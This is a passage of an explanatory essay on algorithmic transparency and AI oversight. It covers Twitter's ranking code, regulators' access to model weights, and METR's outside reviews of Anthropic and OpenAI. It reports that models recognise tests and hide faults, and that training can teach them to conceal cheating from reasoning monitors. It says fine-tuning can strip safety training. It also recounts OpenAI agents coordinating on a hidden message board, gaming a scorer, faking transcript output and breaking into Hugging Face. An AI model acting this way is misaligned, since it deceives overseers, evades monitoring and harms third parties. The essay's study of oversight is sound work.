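| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 3% |
| Report | −369 | 0% | 0.05% |
| **Score** | | **0.185** | **0.236** |

Post B ranks higher although the user is much less likely to like it, because a reply counts 27 times as much as a like. This weighting favours posts that start arguments, unless they are too likely to be reported. If the chance of a report on post B doubled to 0.1 per cent, its score would fall to 0.051 and post A would rank higher.

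The code also showed that posts by paying subscribers could get up to four times their normal score. Twitter had advertised that subscribers got some priority, but not how much. Readers found labels that marked whether an author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk. Twitter said it used the labels only to collect statistics, and soon removed them.

But nobody could use the code to work out how a real post would rank, because Twitter did not publish the neural network's model weights, which are separate from the weights in the table. Without the model weights, a reader knows how the program combines the probabilities but not how the network calculates them. Twitter also withheld the training data and the code for advertising and for much of its safety work. An outsider could not test, for example, whether the network predicted more replies to posts from one political party.

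Nobody outside Twitter could check whether the code it released in March 2023 matched the program on its servers. In February, the newsletter Platformer had reported that engineers multiplied the reach of Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000. No such multiplier seems to appear in the released code. Without a way to check the match, outsiders can't tell from the code whether Twitter had removed the multiplier by then, Twitter had left it out of the release, or the report was wrong.

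Researchers learned more about the effects of Twitter's feed by observing it than by reading its code. In February 2023, before the code was public, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for volunteers with the posts they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm favoured political posts that expressed anger and hostility towards opponents, and the volunteers did not prefer the political posts it chose. Researchers could not have established this result from the published weights, though the weights suggest a reason for it.

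In January 2026, X released the code of a new system that uses a large neural network for most of the ranking and drops nearly all the rules engineers had written by hand. The initial release left out the values of the weights for likes, replies and other responses, so in that respect readers learned less than they had in 2023.

The Commission seems to have considered the published code insufficient. In January 2025, almost two years after the first release, it asked X for internal documents about its recommendation system and any recent changes to it. It also told the company to preserve documents about future changes, and requested access to technical interfaces so that officials could examine for themselves how widely posts from particular accounts spread.

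## Frontier AI: what regulators and outside evaluators can see

Readers could learn little from X's new code about how the feed would rank a post, because a neural network now did most of the ranking. The problem is greater with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few thousand lines of code can express such a model's basic calculation, but the model may have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

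### Training code and serving code

A frontier developer has two main bodies of source code. Training code gives the model text and tasks and adjusts its weights in response to the results. Serving code loads the finished weights onto computers and turns users' requests into answers. These invented lines come from training code for a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers:

```
for task in training_tasks:
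    reasoning, answer = model.attempt(task)
    reward = score(answer)
    if looks_like_cheating(reasoning + answer):
        reward = reward - 5
    adjust_weights(reward)
```

A reviewer might spot a mistake in the fourth line. The program penalises the model for mentioning cheating in its reasoning as well as for cheating in its answer, so the model could learn to cheat without mentioning it. Anyone who monitored its reasoning would then lose a warning sign. But a reviewer can't tell from the code whether the model learned this, and nobody can read the weights as a programmer reads code. Looking at a trillion weights, one a second, would take almost 32,000 years, and a single weight means very little.

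A model with the same weights can also behave differently in two products. A company usually adds instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and may add filters that block some requests. It can also connect the model to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs commands, which can let the model do things like delete files instead of only describing how.

Checking that a build matches its source code is harder for frontier models than for slot machines. An inspector can fingerprint a file of weights but can't easily confirm that the training code produced it. Repeating the training would be very expensive, and tiny differences in the order of calculations would probably lead to different weights.

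### What each kind of access can reveal

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for giving auditors more than black-box access, which only lets them send a model questions and see its answers. At the time, outside audits of the leading private models mostly relied on black-box access. The paper also describes "white-box" access to the model's weights and internal calculations, and "outside-the-box" access to everything around the model, including its source code. The table sets out roughly what each source of information offers.

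| What the evaluator has | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Harmful answers and abilities that someone thought to test for | Rare failures, and behaviour that the model hides during tests |
| Training and serving code | Mistakes in how the developer trains or monitors the model | What the model actually learned |
| Weights | Weak points found by automated search, and abilities that training suppressed | The developer's reasons, and what most of the internal calculations mean |
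| Training data and records | Illegal, biased or planted material, and test questions that leaked into training | How much any one item affected the model |
| Internal documents and staff | Problems the company knows about, and models it has not released | Whatever nobody wrote down or mentioned |

With a model's weights, an evaluator can calculate how a small change to each part of an input would affect the output, and keep adjusting the input to bring the model closer to a failure. With queries alone, she has to guess which prompts might make it misbehave. Words can't change by small amounts, so programs that attack language models use the calculation to choose which words to swap. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that no human tester would try. Outsiders who lack a model's weights can partly get around this by searching on models with public weights. Casper and colleagues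 note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from such searches.

An evaluator with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a few examples. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this often suppresses an ability without removing it. If a little fine-tuning restores the ability, someone who stole the weights could restore it the same way.

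Queries also give only weak evidence that a failure never happens. If 10,000 queries chosen at random from real use produce no harmful answer, the true rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, a model that handled a billion requests a day would fail 300,000 times a day. Evidence from inside the model can sometimes be stronger. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. If no classifier can predict a user's politics from the model's internal activity, the model is unlikely to be adapting its answers in this way. They concede that such methods are still imperfect.

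*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more favourable to queries, arguing that they should be the minimum for any audit because they test the system itself, work for any design and carry fewer risks than deeper access. Google went further when lobbying the EU over the AI Act in 2021, claiming that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code. This is partly right for a neural network, since evaluators may learn less about its behaviour from the code alone than from a day of testing. But the code's limits are also a reason to ask for the weights and training records.

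The argument for queries assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in practice, and this has become doubtful.

### Models that recognise a test

Frontier models can often detect when someone is evaluating them, and their written reasoning sometimes mentions it. Clues may include unlikely coincidences, an invented company with no history, or a temptation that is too convenient. A model that detects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. According to a summary on the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR worried that awareness of evaluations might weaken Anthropic's alignment tests.

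This can make a clean report much weaker evidence. In the first section's example, a clean report from inspectors who caught nine faults in ten cut the chance of a fault from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. Suppose a faulty model has a 50 per cent chance of recognising the whole evaluation and hiding the fault. The detection rate then falls from 90 to 45 per cent, and a clean report leaves about a 35 per cent chance of a fault.

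Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise emissions tests, but an AI model can learn to recognise evaluations without anyone intending it, so its training code would contain no list of test patterns. One way to investigate is to examine the model's internal activity. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed internal signals associated with recognising a test, and in some tests the model then misbehaved more often. Another way is to examine records of real use, the nearest equivalent to measuring a car's exhaust on the road. Regulators and outside evaluators need the company's cooperation or a legal power to do either.

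### What regulators can demand

| Rule | What officials can get | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 74(13) | Source code of a high-risk AI system, as a last resort | Main duties for such systems postponed to December 2027 or later |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Access to a general-purpose model, including its code and weights | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports and summaries of risk assessments | In force since January 2026 |
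| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports and safety frameworks | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| US federal framework | Access to leading models up to 30 days before release | In use, nominally voluntary |

The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if it has too little information to judge whether the provider complies with the Act, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. When investigating a systemic risk, officials do not first have to show that other methods failed, which Article 74 does require.

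The Act mentions access to source code but not to weights. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026, specifies that officials may also ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, the means to inspect and modify its state while it runs, and any access that the provider's employees have. Officials may also make the provider switch off logging of what they do, because a company could otherwise learn the regulator's test questions and train its model to pass the tests.

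In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. Fines for refusing access can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission does not appear to have announced any use of Article 92. It will probably rely more often on its power to demand documents, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the foundation of the whole enforcement system.

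California and New York rely on what companies report about themselves. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model that describes, among other things, the role of outside evaluators. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They can redact trade secrets from what they publish, but must explain the redactions and keep the original text for five years. New York legislators amended their state's law to follow California's closely, but it shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Neither law gives officials a general right to inspect code or model weights. Officials can punish false statements but, like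 the American regulators who received Volkswagen's list of emissions software, they have few ways to discover them.

The federal arrangement is harder to describe because little of it is public. An executive order of June 2026 set up a "voluntary framework" for giving the government early access to leading models, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose details of the testing framework. Outsiders therefore can't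 judge how thorough the testing is or whether it has found anything.

### Trade agreements and their exceptions

Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, bars each country from requiring the others' companies to give access to their software's source code, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, selling or using the software. The article makes an exception for a regulator or court that needs the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding, if there are safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

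Suppose a Canadian developer wants to sell a model in the United States. A law that required it to publish its training code first would probably breach the article, but a demand for the same code after a serious accident would fall within the exception. Routinely reviewing every model before approval, as Nevada does with slot machines, is a less clear case. A regulator could argue that each review is an "examination", and the company could reply that it is not a specific one. The exception does not mention independent researchers or the public, so laws like Switzerland's would be more open to challenge than confidential inspections.

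The clause does not protect an American company from American regulators, and the agreement's digital trade chapter does not apply to government purchasing, so an agency could still insist on seeing the code of a system it buys. The clause also fits frontier models poorly. Under the agreement, an algorithm is a defined sequence of steps, but a model's weights are numbers that result from training and do not appear in the source code. A regulator could reasonably argue that a demand for weights falls outside the article, though no tribunal appears to have decided the question. The EU is not a party to the USMCA, but its agreements with Japan and the United Kingdom contain similar clauses with their own exceptions.

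### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most informative outside examinations of frontier developers in 2026 depended on agreements with the companies, much like the British inspection of Huawei. In September Anthropic promised outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would instead see the withheld information and publish their conclusions.

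METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of Anthropic's models. In May, METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. METR criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey that the report partly relied on. A reader without internal data could make such criticisms but could not work out the correct conclusion about the risk.

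The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on that question at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

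METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The public can see only part of the evidence, a score combining many benchmarks. The score rose at 1.9 times its earlier rate, but equally defensible analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR thought that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not apply to messier work.

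Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public account with its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. The public version of the August risk report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall speedup had exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

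The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for such acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

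The understatement counts as a surfaced problem because finding it depended on a document that outsiders could not see. METR did not need the source code or the weights. According to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models.

### The redactions

METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss and, as quoted by Brinsa, said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

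Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how to accelerate AI research would be valuable to rivals and could speed up a race that worries the company's critics. But Anthropic also benefits from a favourable report, and for this assessment it could redact any non-public information. The terms it announced in October for METR's embedded team sound narrower. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), quotes the company as saying that it cannot veto publication and can require redactions only in categories defined beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Under older terms, Anthropic could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and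 Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, but it made no redactions.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also considers METR understaffed and points out that Anthropic can end its access at any time. The centre that inspected Huawei's equipment had 39 people, which makes the criticism of METR's staffing hard to dismiss. METR's findings have been unwelcome enough to suggest that its judgement is independent, but it has no authority over Anthropic. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, although a bank can't end its examiners' access.

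Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised the company for allowing the assessment and suggested that Congress subpoena the unredacted version. A regulator with the EU's powers could also ask for the evidence without having to publish it.

### The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

METR's other investigation concerned an incident that was already public. In July 2026, AI agents (models that use tools to work through long tasks by themselves) at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each had to break into a target program and retrieve a secret string called a flag.

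METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined what the agents had done. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices without payment, according to the report's opening statement, which beSpacific reposted. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning.

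*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) is one investigator's summary of the findings. It reports that on 8 July an agent that considered its task impossible to solve legitimately set up a message board on an internal system. Within hours, more than fifty agents were posting there, and they soon worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, which should have been enough to pass. But the agents had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded from it that an automatic scorer would fail anyone who had obviously cheated, so they began trying to make their cheating look legitimate.

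Some agents ended their runs so that others could learn how the scorer responded. Others found a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and more than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained output faked in this way. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn more about the scorer. The investigators rarely saw agents trying to deceive people rather than the scorer.

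The investigators uncovered the motive and the faked transcripts, though they did not discover the break-in itself. Reading ExploitGym's code might have shown that its flags were predictable, but it would not have shown that hundreds of agents would cooperate to exploit this. The investigators learned about the cooperation from records of what the agents wrote and did.

The agreement with OpenAI restricted the investigation to the agents' behaviour, almost entirely between 7 and 13 July. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix them. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and their compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July, but both were out of scope. The investigators also could not question the internal model behind most of the activity, which OpenAI had withdrawn even from its own researchers. A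 regulator with legal power to investigate would not have to accept such limits. The Decoder reported that METR had itself called for companies to log such incidents and for independent researchers to investigate the causes of the worst ones.

The investigators had too little time to read every transcript, so they analysed them with OpenAI's models, mainly one that had played a minor part in the attack. One analysis did not make clear that an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a misleading description. The investigators saw no sign that the model was unclear on purpose, but an evaluator that depends on the models of the company it is evaluating has a new kind of conflict of interest.

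### When AI reads the source code

AI has also made ordinary code review cheaper. California's reviewers would have needed about 8,000 hours to read Sequoia's 800,000 lines of voting software. At ten tokens (the short pieces of text a language model processes) per line and an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, one pass through the same code with a language model would cost $40. A hundred passes to look for different kinds of fault would cost $4,000.

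AI models now find real software flaws in large numbers. More than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. With these models, a regulator with a small staff could examine code that it would previously have left in escrow, and test a manufacturer's claim that the code is too long for anyone to read.

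People still have to confirm and fix the flaws that the model reports. A raw count can mean little, as the 19,400 warnings about the Alcotest's code showed, and even confirmed flaws may go unfixed for a long time. In a public list of flaws found by Anthropic's AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

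That delay makes publication riskier, because attackers can run the same models on the same code. The Spanish government's warning about undiscovered flaws in BOSCO would carry more weight today than when its experts wrote it. So far attackers have exploited only about 1.4 per cent of recorded vulnerabilities. That share has stayed steady, but with twice as many vulnerabilities recorded, it means twice as many exploited. But AI also makes it easier to analyse an executable without its source code, so keeping the code secret gives less protection than it used to. It would be sensible for approved reviewers to search the code with AI first, for the owner to fix the flaws they find, and for the code then to be published by a fixed date.

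### Should regulators have the weights?

Part of the case for giving regulators access to a model's weights is that testing it with queries has limits. With the weights, officials could search for failures that queries would miss, check whether the model behaves well only because it recognises a test, and fine-tune it to find out what it could do if someone misused it. They could do this before release, when there are no records of public use to study.

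The main argument against it is the risk of theft. Someone who steals training code still needs the data and a great many computers to use it, whereas someone who steals the weights has the finished model. A trillion weights stored at one byte each would fit on a portable drive, and the developer could not recall or update the copy. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can almost entirely undo a model's safety training, so the model's refusals would not stop a thief for long.

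Governments do lose secrets. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken records on more than 21 million people, many of them from background investigations. The risk of theft grows with the number of copies. If ten regulators each held a copy, and each copy had an independent 2 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 18 per cent.

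However, regulators can use weights without holding them. Casper and colleagues propose an interface through which evaluators run their own analyses while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Evaluators could prepare these analyses on a mock model that they can access fully. Some results could still let someone reconstruct the weights, so the developer needs a way to object to a request and have a third party decide. Inspectors who need complete freedom could work in a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites.

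These arrangements address most of the concern about theft, but an agency still needs people who can attack and interpret a frontier model, and companies pay such people very well. It may also need a lot of computing power. Analysing the transcripts from roughly one week of the Hugging Face incident used tokens worth about $400,000 at OpenAI's list prices.

An agency that can't yet do this work would probably learn more from internal documents, records of real use and interviews with staff. Both METR investigations relied on these sources, and someone who stole them couldn't use them to run the model. They would be a poor substitute if the developer did not know about a fault, such as a back door that someone had planted in the training data.

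Leaving the weights with the company also means that the model officials examine in the secure room might not be the one customers use, a problem similar to one gambling inspectors face. Officials could fingerprint the weights, standing instructions and filters they examined and compare them with those on the machines that serve the public. They would need access to the hosting infrastructure, which the European Commission can now demand.
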